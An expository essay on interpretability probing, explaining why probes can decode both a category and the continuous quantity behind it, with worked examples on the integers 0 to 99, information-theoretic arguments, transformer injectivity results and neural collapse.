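# Why probes can decode both a category and the continuous parameter behind it

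## Probes, parameters and categories

A probe is a small supervised model that learns to predict some property of a neural network's input from the network's internal activity. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network carries at a given stage of processing, such as a word's part of speech, a city's location or a number's size. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the idea to neuroscience, where experimenters had already fitted such models to recordings of brain activity. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, dates the first uses of probes on language data to about 2015.

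Many of the categories that researchers probe for are defined by a continuous quantity. For example, whether a number is large depends on its magnitude, and whether a city is in the tropics depends on its latitude. Probes can often decode both the category and the quantity from the same internal activity, but this does not show which one the network uses.

### Training and scoring a probe

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Roughly, each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using the network's weights (numbers set during training) and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activations, written h. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and computes a separate h for every token at every layer, so an experimenter has to choose both a layer and a token position. In Meta's language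 model Llama 3.1 8B, each h contains 4,096 numbers.

To build a probe, the experimenter runs the network on many inputs whose property is already known, saves h for each one, leaves the network's weights alone, and fits a second model that goes from h to the property. The usual choice is a linear probe, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write in this form:

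ŷ = f(Wh + b)

Here ŷ is the prediction, and W and b are the probe's coefficients. The function f turns the raw scores into probabilities when the probe predicts a label, and leaves them unchanged when it predicts a quantity. A linear probe for a quantity measures how far h lies along one direction, and a linear probe for a two-way label divides the space of activations with a flat surface. A multi-layer probe adds one or more layers of nonlinear units between h and the prediction, so it can also detect curved or scattered patterns.

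The experimenter then tests the probe on held-out inputs, which were not used to fit it. Without this test, a good fit would mean very little. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026), for example, fits ordinary linear regressions to 4,500 activations and tests them on another 500. Such a regression has 4,096 coefficients, so it could explain about nine tenths of the variation in 4,500 random targets, and only the test on the 500 held-out cases would show that the fit was spurious.

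For labels, the standard score is accuracy, the share of held-out inputs that the probe labels correctly. An accuracy needs a baseline beside it, such as the score from always guessing the commonest label. For quantities the standard score is R², the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reports R² for probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from Llama-2 models' activations on the places' names. R² is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that always guesses the mean, and negative for one that does worse than that. On places around the world, a linear probe of the 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.881, and a multi-layer probe with 256 units reached 0.897. On the dates of news headlines, the linear probe scored 0.564 and the multi-layer probe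 0.467. A more flexible probe can do worse on new inputs because it has more room to fit chance patterns in its training data.

R² also needs a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Gurnee and Tegmark's scores with the score that a model can reach from counts of short runs of text. If the spelling of a name already reveals much of the location, less of a high R² is due to anything the network has computed.

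### The integers from 0 to 99

Take a language model that reads sentences containing an integer between 0 and 99, and save h at the last token of the integer. The parameter, written θ, is the quantity that generated the input, in this case the integer's magnitude. The category label, c, is "50 or more". A rule g fixes the label from the parameter, so that c = g(θ), with g(θ) = 1 when θ is at least 50 and g(θ) = 0 otherwise. The whole arrangement is a chain:

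θ → input → h, with c = g(θ)

The network receives text, not θ or c themselves. The same magnitude can appear as "37" or "thirty-seven", in a sentence about coins or one about temperatures, and h will also encode some of this wording and context. The experimenter supplies the magnitude and category by using a rule to assign a value of each to every input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls such a rule a labelling function. θ and c are thus two sets of labels for the same activations.

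Accuracy and R² behave differently on this example. Half the integers fall on each side of the line, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The variance of the integers from 0 to 99 is about 833. A regression probe that misses each integer by exactly 5, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, scores R² = 1 − 25/833, or 0.97, even though it may place 52 at 47, on the wrong side of the line. The same probe scored only on the integers from 50 to 59, whose variance is 8.25, gets an R² of about −2. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) makes this point about probes for places and dates, where R² stops being informative inside a small group because its denominator is tiny. Its remedy is to report the typical error in degrees or years.

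The magnitude θ determines the category c, but each category allows fifty different magnitudes. Probes often learn a property that merely correlates with the one of interest. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true but did badly on negated statements, probably because they had learned a correlate of truth. In that case, experimenters could write sentences that had one property without the other. With the integers, they can vary magnitude within a category, but they cannot vary the category while holding magnitude fixed.

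### Four claims about a property

When a probe succeeds, researchers commonly say that the network "represents" the property. Belinkov notes that the early literature drew conclusions from such successes about the quality, readability or usability of the information, often without defining these terms. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four things that philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "represents": that an internal state carries information, that the information is useful for the system's goals, that it has a usable format, and that the system actually uses it. For probing, a slightly different division is more convenient. Each of the following claims can be made about both magnitude and "50 or more".

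- The property is decodable, meaning that a probe from some stated family can predict it from h on held-out inputs. This is false if no probe in that family does better than a guess made without h.
- The property is decodable by a simple probe, in most studies a linear one. This is false if linear probes fail on held-out inputs, even where a multi-layer probe succeeds.
- The activations are arranged around the property, so that distances between activations follow it. This is false if inputs with very different values of the property lie no further apart than inputs with the same or similar values.
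- Later computation uses the property. This is false if changing the property in h, and nothing else in h, never alters what the network computes afterwards.

These claims are not always true together. Baker and colleagues give the example of the eye, where the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but a linear probe could read it only after further processing. They also imagine a rat in a maze whose brain activity carries the texture of the walls in a readable form, although texture has no bearing on finding the food.

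Whether a probe counts as simple also depends on the shape of the code. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes did poorly at recovering the model's answer in three-digit arithmetic. Another probe in that paper projects h onto a plane and reads off an angle, which suits a network that arranges numbers around a circle. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) likewise found that a sinusoidal probe beat plain regression on models' embeddings of number tokens. A failed linear regression therefore does not show that magnitude is absent, and a report of decodability should always name the family of probes used.

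A probe may succeed by reading one direction among thousands while the overall layout of activations follows something else, so the layout has to be measured separately. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) measured distances between the activations for different numbers in six language models. It compared a description in which distance depended only on the difference between the numbers' logarithms with one that added a fixed jump for pairs on opposite sides of the line between 9 and 10. The description with the jump fitted better at every layer in the main analysis, though the average gain in rank correlation was modest, between 0.023 and 0.087 depending on the model. This suggests that magnitude and category can both shape the layout at once. Cacioli attributes the jump to the written change from one digit to two, not to any concept of a large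 number. This is a reason to put the line at 50 in the example, where the digit count stays the same.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) is the clearest example of the gap between what probes can decode and what models use. Yuchi and colleagues asked language models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, for example 5.7 × 10² against 580. Linear probes on the activations of seven open models gave the right answer between 93% and 99% of the time. The models' written answers were right only 50 to 70% of the time, and Mistral-7B, at 50%, almost always named the second number. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt for written answers included a worked example and the prompt for probing did not. Yuchi and colleagues say they did not test how the models use the information the probes decoded.

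### Two teams and one layer

Suppose two research teams study the integers from 0 to 99 in the same network. One team fits a classifier to the activations of layer 12, finds that it separates numbers below 50 from the rest almost without error, and reports that the network represents the category "large number". The other team fits a linear regression to the same activations, gets an R² of 0.97, and reports that the network represents magnitude. Both experiments are sound, and each shows that a simple probe can decode the variable that the team tested. Each team then describes the network in terms of that variable because it was the one they had used to label their data.

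An early probing paper, *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015), trained one logistic model per attribute on word vectors for 260 countries. The models predicted continent with an accuracy of 0.98, against 0.84 for the majority guess, and latitude and longitude with a rank error of 0.07, against 0.30 for guessing the mean. A country's location largely determines its continent. The two scores are on different scales, so they don't show whether the vectors encode continent or location better. Gupta and colleagues evaluated labels and quantities separately because they had no measure that fitted both. Their model also predicted telephone calling codes well, with a rank error of 0.12. Calling codes follow geography (those that begin with 2 are mostly African), so a probe can predict the code from a vector that encodes location. Few people would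 conclude that the vectors represent telephone codes, but the probing result for them has the same form as the result for latitude.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that their probes could score well even if the model had no spatial features. If a model had a separate yes-or-no feature for membership of each country, a latitude probe could give each feature a coefficient equal to that country's latitude and add them up. This would place every city at the centre of its country, but the geographic information would come from the probe rather than the model. To check for this, they trained probes with all the places in one country left out, then tested them on that country. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.170, on a scale where chance is 0.5. The probes tended to get the missing country's relative direction right and its absolute position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark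 call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, and they acknowledge that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that ignores national borders could produce the same result.

A more powerful probe would not settle the matter. Ivanova and colleagues point out that comparing two sets of features with an unrestricted probe "provides no insight whatsoever" when one set is a fixed function of the other. The label "50 or more" is a fixed function of magnitude.

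The dispute matters because the two teams should expect different behaviour from the network. Given an input outside the usual range, such as 137, a network that uses magnitude can place it above 99, and later layers can treat it as the larger number. A network that uses only the category can at best treat 137 as another large number. The two networks would also differ on a new task, such as sorting numbers at 60. The one with magnitude needs only a new threshold, but a network that has kept only "50 or more" cannot tell 55 from 65.

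Near the boundary the expectations differ again. A network that relies on a slightly noisy magnitude should confuse 49 with 51 and hardly ever 10 with 90, while a network with a clean category could separate 49 from 50 as sharply as any other pair. (If an earlier layer computed the category from a noisy magnitude, the mistakes near the line would carry over, so errors there do not rule the category out.)

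Yuchi and colleagues trained two probes on the last token of a question comparing two numbers. One recovers the parameter log₂(a/b), which measures how much larger one number is than the other, and the other recovers the category "a is larger than b", which is the sign of that parameter. For three of the seven models, taking the sign of the predicted log-ratio worked about as well as direct classification. For the other four, the classifier was much more accurate when the two numbers were close, and Yuchi and colleagues presume that these models carry out the comparison itself. That is plausible, but part of the gap could come from the probes, because a regression is fitted to the whole range of ratios, while a classifier's fit depends mostly on cases near the boundary.

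Editing the activations, rather than only probing them, shows most clearly whether later layers use the magnitude or only the category. Suppose an edit changes the magnitude in h from 30 to 45. If later layers use the magnitude, the network should now answer that the number is larger than 40, but its answer to whether the number is at least 50 should stay the same. If they use only the category, neither answer should change, because 30 and 45 are both below the category boundary of 50.

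## Why a representation of the parameter also yields the category

The team that decoded magnitude from layer 12 could have predicted the other team's success without a second experiment. Its regression already estimates each integer, and checking whether the estimate is at least 50 gives the category. The same reasoning applies to any category that depends only on a parameter.

1. The activations are lossless about θ, which means that two inputs with different values of θ never produce the same h.
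2. A function r therefore exists that takes every h back to its parameter, so that r(h) = θ.
3. Since c = g(θ), it follows that c = g(r(h)). Applying r and then g leads from the activations to the category.
4. A flexible enough probe, with enough labelled examples, can learn this composed function.

A lossless representation can have more than one h for the same integer. For example, "37" and "thirty-seven" can produce different activations, as long as r maps both to 37. The network never has to compute g, and the argument works for any g, including "43 or more" and "prime". If the argument's premises hold, a classifier will succeed on "50 or more" even in a network that uses only magnitude.

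If the representation is lossless, the composed function must exist. We need experiments to find out whether real activations are lossless and whether a probe can find the function from a finite set of examples.

### Errors near the boundary

A probe can recover the category even if the representation of θ is lossy. If a layer confused 10 with 11, a probe could still tell whether the number was 50 or more, because both are below 50. Only confusions between numbers on opposite sides of 50 make the category harder to recover, and how often they occur depends on how precise the estimate of θ is.

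Suppose the estimate misses by an error e that behaves the same way everywhere, and the numbers lie evenly over a range of width W. A number at distance x from the boundary ends up in the wrong category only if the error points towards the boundary and is larger than x. Adding up that probability over all distances, on both sides, gives the average size of the error:

share of inputs in the wrong category ≈ (mean of |e|) / W

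For the probe that misses every integer by exactly 5, this share is 5/100, so its accuracy on "50 or more" is 95%. It mislabels 50 to 54 when its estimates are too low and 45 to 49 when they are too high, and labels every other integer correctly.

Finer categories suffer more, because each boundary adds its own mistakes. With ten categories, one for each run of ten integers, there are nine boundaries and the share of mistakes rises to 45%. The same probe, still with an R² of 0.97, now has an accuracy of 55%. (A classifier trained directly on the labels might do better, since part of the error may come from the regression and not from h.)

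### The argument in bits

Information theory states the argument without mentioning any particular probe. The entropy H of a variable is the average number of bits needed to specify its value. For the integers from 0 to 99, all equally likely, H(θ) is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, and H(c) is 1 bit. The mutual information between a label T and a representation R is the amount by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty about T:

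I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

If h preserves all information about the magnitude, knowing h leaves no uncertainty about θ or c. The activations then carry 6.64 bits about the magnitude and the full 1 bit about the category.

The data-processing inequality is the rule that computation cannot create information. For any function f,

I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

For example, replacing h with a yes-or-no answer to whether the magnitude is 50 or more cuts the information about magnitude from 6.64 bits to 1. The inequality also applies to the network, which computes h from the text, so h can never carry more information about a label than the text does.

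Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that under one assumption h cannot carry less either. They considered BERT, a language model from Google, and labels such as a word's part of speech. Their assumption is that BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations. They defend it by noting that there are only countably many sentences, but uncountably many vectors for them to land on. BERT then has an inverse, and applying the inequality twice gives

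I(T; sentence) ≥ I(T; BERT(sentence)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(sentence))) = I(T; sentence)

The first and last terms are the same quantity, so all the terms are equal. A lossless representation therefore carries the same amount of information about any label as its input does.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex, contrary to the common preference for simple probes. A probe's cross-entropy, the average negative log probability it assigns to the correct labels, is never smaller than the true remaining uncertainty H(T | R). Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. For "50 or more", where H(T) is 1 bit, a probe with a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits shows that h carries at least 0.7 bits, and a larger probe with a cross-entropy of 0.05 bits raises the bound to 0.95.

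A sufficiently complex probe meets the requirement of flexibility. Pimentel and colleagues cite the standard result that a network with one hidden layer can represent any function over a bounded region, though it may need a very large number of hidden units.

The requirement of enough data is harder to meet, as Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show. In eleven languages, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence around it. In principle, a BERT vector determines the word and hence its fastText vector, so BERT cannot carry less information than fastText about the part of speech. Yet the best probe did better on BERT than on fastText in only five of the languages, even though they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. In Turkish, with about 38,000 training words, the best probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty,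 against 0.23 for the best probe on fastText. They attribute the results that should be impossible to the finite training sets. So a probe can fail to learn a function that exists, even with tens of thousands of examples.

If every layer is lossless, then layer 1, layer 12 and the raw text all contain 1 bit about the category and 6.64 bits about the magnitude. A perfect probe would score the same on all of them by this measure, and the two teams would learn nothing about the network from its success. Pimentel and colleagues agree that perfect probes would yield insights about language, not about the representations, and they suggest studying how easily a probe can extract the information instead.

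Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, tried to restore the differences by limiting the data. They treat the probe as a learner that starts out not knowing how the activations relate to the label and updates on N labelled examples. The score is the number of bits by which the activations then improve its predictions. The data-processing inequality does not hold for this score, so a later layer can score higher than the text it came from. The score can also fall below zero, as it did when BERT's long vectors led a learner with very little data to overfit and predict worse than one that ignored them. As N grows without limit, the score approaches the ordinary mutual information, or the usable information for the family of probes if that family is too narrow to contain the true relationship.

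### Do language models keep the whole prompt?

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences produce different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* for decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind Llama and GPT models. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. If a network has smooth components, starts with random weights and is trained for any finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps, then with probability one, all prompts up to a fixed length produce different final-layer activations at their last token.

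The proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the network's weights. Because the network's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where the distance is zero. A step of gradient descent cannot collapse a region of possible weights that has volume into a set that has none, so the result still holds after training.

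In the running example, the prompt determines the integer, so if the activations separate all prompts, they also separate all magnitudes. The composition argument then applies.

The theorem also applies to untrained networks, so even activations from random weights preserve all information about the integer's magnitude, including whether it is at least 50. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result to outputs. Different prompts almost surely produce different probability distributions over the next token, so in principle these distributions can also be used to tell whether the integer was at least 50.

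Nikolaou and colleagues then searched existing models for collisions, which are pairs of prompts with identical activations. They took 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia, code and other sources, compared about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last, while the threshold for counting as identical was 0.000001. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. They compared more than 343 billion pairs per model and again found no collisions. Both tests covered only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts.

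The theorem concerns idealised networks that compute with real numbers. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended it to every layer but stressed that the proof does not cover low-precision arithmetic or clipped training updates. He also worked out how much disturbance a lossless code can tolerate. If m is the smallest distance between the activations of any two prompts in a set, and every vector moves by less than m/2, no two can become identical. If vectors can move further, the closest two can both land on their midpoint.

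Rounding is one such disturbance. When von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 8 bits per number, he found no collisions among about 100,000 texts. At 4 bits he found 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had reported no collisions in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the weights rather than the activations.

Some pairs of prompts produce nearly identical activations even without extra rounding. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) studies pairs of sequences that are identical except that one repeats its last token once more. It proves that, if the effect of position fades with distance, the two last-token activations become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. When Google's Gemma 7B was asked how many ones a string contained, the difference between the activations was near the limit of machine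 precision at about 50 digits. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) still lists this collapse among the architecture's weaknesses.

This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a distance above zero but not one large enough to survive rounding. Whether the problem arises depends on the choice of parameter. If θ is the number of ones in a string, then 50 and 51 may be practically indistinguishable in h, in which case a probe for "51 or more" will fail at that boundary. This problem does not arise if θ is an integer written in digits, as in the running example.

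### When one straight cut is enough

So far the probe could be any function. Whether a linear probe suffices depends on how h represents the parameter. In the simplest case, a straight code, projecting h onto one direction gives a number x equal to θ. A linear probe can then decode the category "50 or more" by computing x − 49.5, which is positive for 50 and above and negative for 49 and below.

A straight code also lets a linear probe read any number of ordered intervals. A probe for K classes computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities without changing which is largest. Let the boundaries between the intervals be t₁ < t₂ < … < t₍K−1₎, and give class k the score

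s₁ = x, and sₖ = kx − (t₁ + … + t₍k−1₎) for k > 1

Each score is a straight line in x, and the slopes increase from 1 to K. Neighbouring scores differ by sₖ₊₁ − sₖ = x − tₖ, so class k+1 scores higher than class k exactly when x is above the boundary tₖ between them. If x lies in interval k, the scores rise from class 1 to class k and then fall, so class k has the highest score.

For example, suppose small numbers are 0 to 29, medium ones 30 to 69 and large ones 70 to 99. Their scores are x, 2x − 29.5 and 3x − 99, respectively. At x = 50 the scores are 50, 70.5 and 51, so the probe outputs "medium". At x = 80 they are 80, 130.5 and 141, so it outputs "large". All three scores use the same direction in h, which exists because h represents magnitude.

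A linear probe cannot reproduce a two-way label for a band in the middle, such as "between 40 and 60" inclusive. The probe computes a single score ax + b, which changes sign at most once as x increases, but the band needs a change at each edge. The probe does best by answering "no" for every integer, which gives 79% accuracy, the same as guessing without h. The difficulty comes partly from the experimenter's choice of labels. If the labels are "below", "within" and "above", the three-class probe classifies every integer correctly, and the experimenter can merge the outer two classes afterwards. A multi-layer probe can also solve the two-way version with just two hidden units, by detecting "40 or more" and "61 or more" and subtracting the second from the first.

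Now suppose that h contains both θ and θ². Plotted against each other, these two numbers trace a parabola, and a straight line can cut a parabola twice. The score

100θ − θ² − 2389.75

is linear in the pair (θ, θ²), and it is positive exactly for the integers from 40 to 60. At 40 it equals 10.25 and at 39 it equals −10.75. The curved code carries no more information than the straight one, since anyone who has θ can compute θ². The only change is that a linear probe no longer has to do the squaring itself. With θ³ as well, the probe could handle labels that switch three times, and so on for higher powers.

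Circles behave in a similar way. Suppose the network places the integers around a circle like the hours on a clock, so that h contains cos φ and sin φ, with φ = 3.6° × θ. An arc with its centre at angle φ₀ that reaches δ to either side consists of the points for which

cos φ₀ · cos φ + sin φ₀ · sin φ ≥ cos δ

The left side is linear in the two coordinates, so one straight line separates the whole arc from the rest of the circle. For "between 40 and 60", the centre is at 180° and δ is 37.8°, so the condition becomes cos φ ≤ −0.79. "50 or more" covers half of the circle, so one line separates it too. A linear probe cannot decode "even" here, because the label switches at every step and a line crosses a circle at most twice.

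On this circular code, a linear classifier is perfect for "50 or more", but a linear regression for magnitude reaches an R² of only about 0.61, because no linear function of the two coordinates can rise steadily around the circle and then drop from 99 back to 0. A researcher who used only linear probes would decode the category perfectly and the magnitude only moderately well, although the code specifies every integer exactly. A poor regression score alongside a good classification score is therefore weak evidence that a network represents only the category.

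### A lossless code that no probe can read

A network could randomly shuffle the integers, so that 0 becomes 71, 1 becomes 8 and so on, and store only the shuffled number in h. No two integers share a code, so h still carries 6.64 bits about magnitude and 1 bit about the category. Along the shuffled line, however, "50 or more" switches between yes and no about 50 times. A flexible probe can still learn the code as a table with 100 entries. Such a probe scores perfectly on new sentences about the same integers, but does no better than chance on integers that were missing from the training set. This is a reason to hold out whole values of θ, not just individual sentences, when testing a probe.

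Even the table is useless if the scramble is stronger. Suppose that h is the entire prompt, encrypted with a secure cipher and a secret key. Every prompt has its own h, so "37 coins" and "37 degrees" get unrelated codes, and memorising one doesn't help with the other. Decrypting h and comparing the number with 50 gives the category without error, so the composed function exists, and a computer with the key can run it quickly. A probe has only labelled examples. It would have to break the cipher to predict the category of new prompts better than chance, so no feasible probe will get past 50% accuracy, even though h still contains the full bit of information about the category by the result of Pimentel and colleagues.

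Nobody has suggested that language models encrypt their inputs this way, but the example shows that an injective representation can keep information that a probe can't recover. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. Apart from rounding, that is correct, but it would also be correct of the encrypted code. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical standard, counting a model as invertible if someone can actually find a function that inverts it.

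By that standard, the results for real models depend on tools and effort. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers a prompt one token at a time by trying candidate tokens in the network until one reproduces the observed activations. It recovered all of their 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in 28 seconds on average, whereas trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. But the algorithm has access to the network's weights, which serve as the key, and it uses the activations at every position, not just the last. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from a single vector to future work.

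Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran a different search on the same model, using ten-token prompts from web text. With limits of 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per token, the search recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. Raising the limits to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates increased this to 97.5%. Injectivity guaranteed a single correct answer in every case, so the hidden states had enough information to identify every prompt, and the first search missed about a third of them because its limits were too low.

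## When a representation of the category also yields the parameter

The team that decoded "50 or more" from layer 12 could not have predicted the other team's success in the same way, because fifty integers share each label and no function can recover 73 from "50 or more".

Because c is a function of θ, the information that h carries about the magnitude splits into two parts:

I(θ; h) = I(c; h) + I(θ; h | c)

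The last term, the within-category information, is how much information h provides about the magnitude once the category is known. The sum is 1 + 5.64 = 6.64 bits for a lossless representation of the integers from 0 to 99, and 1 + 0 = 1 bit for a representation that contains only the category label.

Even so, probes often decode a parameter from networks that learned only to categorise. This happens for three separate reasons: the label correlates with the parameter, the network's confidence in the label tends to vary with the parameter, and training seldom removes every difference between members of a category.

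### How much the label alone predicts

Suppose that h contains a single number, 1 for integers of 50 or more and 0 for the rest. A regression for magnitude makes the smallest squared error by predicting the average of each half, which is 24.5 for the lower half and 74.5 for the upper. The variance of the integers within each half is 208.25, against 833.25 for the whole range, so

R² = 1 − 208.25/833.25 ≈ 0.75

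The typical error is the square root of 208.25, or about 14. This probe outputs only two values and gives the same one for 50 and 99, but a reader who saw only the R² might well conclude that the network represents magnitude.

The same calculation works for any number of categories. Take a parameter that lies evenly over a range of width W, and cut the range into K equal bins. The variance over the whole range is W²/12. Within one bin it is (W/K)²/12, which is smaller by a factor of K². A probe that has only the bin to go on therefore scores

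R² = 1 − 1/K²

| Equal bins (K) | R² from the bin alone | Typical error on the integers 0 to 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 1.4 |

The regression team's R² of 0.97 is about what six bins would give. It rules out a network that represents only whether an integer is 50 or more, but not one that sorts integers into six size classes and discards the differences within each class. Gurnee and Tegmark's R² of 0.881 for places around the world is slightly below the 0.889 that a three-by-three grid would give if places were spread evenly over a rectangle. Real places cluster, so the exact equivalent differs, but an R² near 0.9 clearly does not require a fine-grained map.

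The R² that a category label alone achieves depends on the parameter's distribution. It equals the share of the parameter's variance that lies between the categories. For a normal distribution split at its mean, this is 2/π, or about 0.64. If an experimenter tested only the integers from 0 to 9 and from 90 to 99, it would be 0.996, because hardly any of the variance lies within the two groups. A reported R² for a parameter therefore needs another baseline, the R² that the category label alone achieves on the same inputs.

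### Confidence as a measurement

Classifiers usually compute how strongly the evidence favours each category, and convert this into a label only at the end. If the strength of the evidence rises steadily with the parameter, anyone who knows one can work out the other.

Consider two equally likely categories. In one, θ follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and in the other, a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. (The category is not a fixed function of θ here, since a value near 0 could come from either.) By Bayes' rule, the odds of the second category are the ratio of the two densities at θ. Taking the logarithm gives

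log [P(c = 1 | θ) / P(c = 0 | θ)] = −(θ − 1)²/2 + (θ + 1)²/2 = 2θ

At θ = 0.5 the log-odds are 1, which is a confidence of 73%, and at θ = 1.5 they are 3, or 95%. θ is exactly half the log-odds, so a network that has learned the right confidence for this task also encodes θ, even if h contains nothing else. A linear probe can decode θ because a standard classifier computes the log-odds as a weighted sum of its last activations, and the probe can halve that sum.

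A sharp boundary has the same effect if the input is noisy. Suppose a network receives a reading of each integer that includes a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The optimal confidence that the true number is 50 or more is about 71% for a reading of 55 and about 94% for a reading of 65. The confidence therefore determines the reading, which is the network's best evidence of the magnitude.

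Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, proved a more general version. A network receives a series of noisy, distorted observations of a point with D coordinates and must classify which side of several straight boundaries the point lies on. The ideal confidence for each boundary depends on the distance from the best estimate of the point to that boundary, relative to the noise, so inverting the confidence gives the distance. With at least D boundaries in sufficiently different directions, the distances determine all the coordinates. They then trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on this task with points in a square. They fitted a linear probe for the coordinates on three quarters of the square and tested it on the remaining quarter. The median r² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the probe was trained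 on the whole square.

The argument fails when confidence saturates. Without noise, the ideal confidence is 0% or 100% for every input, whatever its distance from the boundary. Vafidis and colleagues' formula does not apply here, and a network they trained on noiseless inputs did not form the same two-dimensional map of the square. Adding more noise during training made the probes generalise better, although the networks' own classification accuracy fell to the low 90s. The integers in the running example are given as digits, without noise, so a network could be equally certain about 51 and 99.

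Decoding also fails when there are too few categories to determine all the parameters. If a network judges whether two integers add up to 100 or more, its confidence may reveal their sum but not the integers themselves, because 30 and 60 get the same confidence as 45 and 45. Vafidis and colleagues found that probes did badly when there were fewer boundaries than coordinates. Even one parameter can be ambiguous if confidence does not rise steadily with it. If the category is "between 40 and 60", for example, readings of 35 and 65 have the same ideal confidence.

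With many categories, confidence can fix many parameters at once. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved this for one model of how categories arise. Each category has a centre v on a sphere, and the hidden parameters z of its members scatter around the centre with a density proportional to exp(κ⟨v, z⟩), where a larger κ means a tighter category. An unknown function then turns z into the input without losing anything. If categories i and j are equally common, the log-odds between them are

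κ⟨vᵢ − vⱼ, z⟩

This is linear in z, just as 2θ was linear in θ. If there are enough centres and they are spread out enough, a classifier that reaches the lowest possible value of the usual training loss must represent z up to a linear transformation.

In simulations with five parameters, 100 categories and κ = 10, a linear probe recovered the parameters with an R² of 0.998. Correlation with the label cannot explain that score, because the label accounts for only about two thirds of the variance in z at this concentration. R² fell to 0.821 with 20 parameters, and to 0.655 with five parameters and much tighter categories (κ = 50). Tight categories leave little doubt about the label, so saturated confidence may have contributed to the second drop. But the label alone accounts for about 92% of the variance at κ = 50, so saturation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The network must also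 have arranged the categories in a way that a linear probe could not undo. Reizinger and colleagues suspect that the training samples were too close to the centres.

### What training leaves behind within a category

A classifier that assigns every label with complete confidence may still represent members of the same category differently, because nothing in its training removed those differences. Research on neural collapse examines how far training removes them.

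Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied image classifiers whose training continued after they already labelled practically all their training images correctly. They trained 480 models, using three architectures and seven datasets, and recorded the activations that feed the final classification step. The total covariance of these activations is the sum of two parts:

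Σ(total) = Σ(between categories) + Σ(within categories)

As training went on, the variation in activations within categories became negligible compared with the variation between them. The activations for all the training images in a category converged on their average, and the averages of the different categories moved to equal distances from one another.

After a complete collapse, a probe could use only the label, and the bin formula would give its R². If a network collapsed in this way on ten bins of magnitude, its activations for 0 to 9 would be as far from those for 10 to 19 as from those for 90 to 99, so their layout would not reflect numerical order. A linear probe for magnitude would still reach an R² of 0.99, because a linear function can take any ten chosen values at ten equidistant points. Networks that learn categories as an ordered scale may have a different layout. *Ordinal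 Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) cites a proof that in ordinal regression, the class averages settle on a single line in order of rank.

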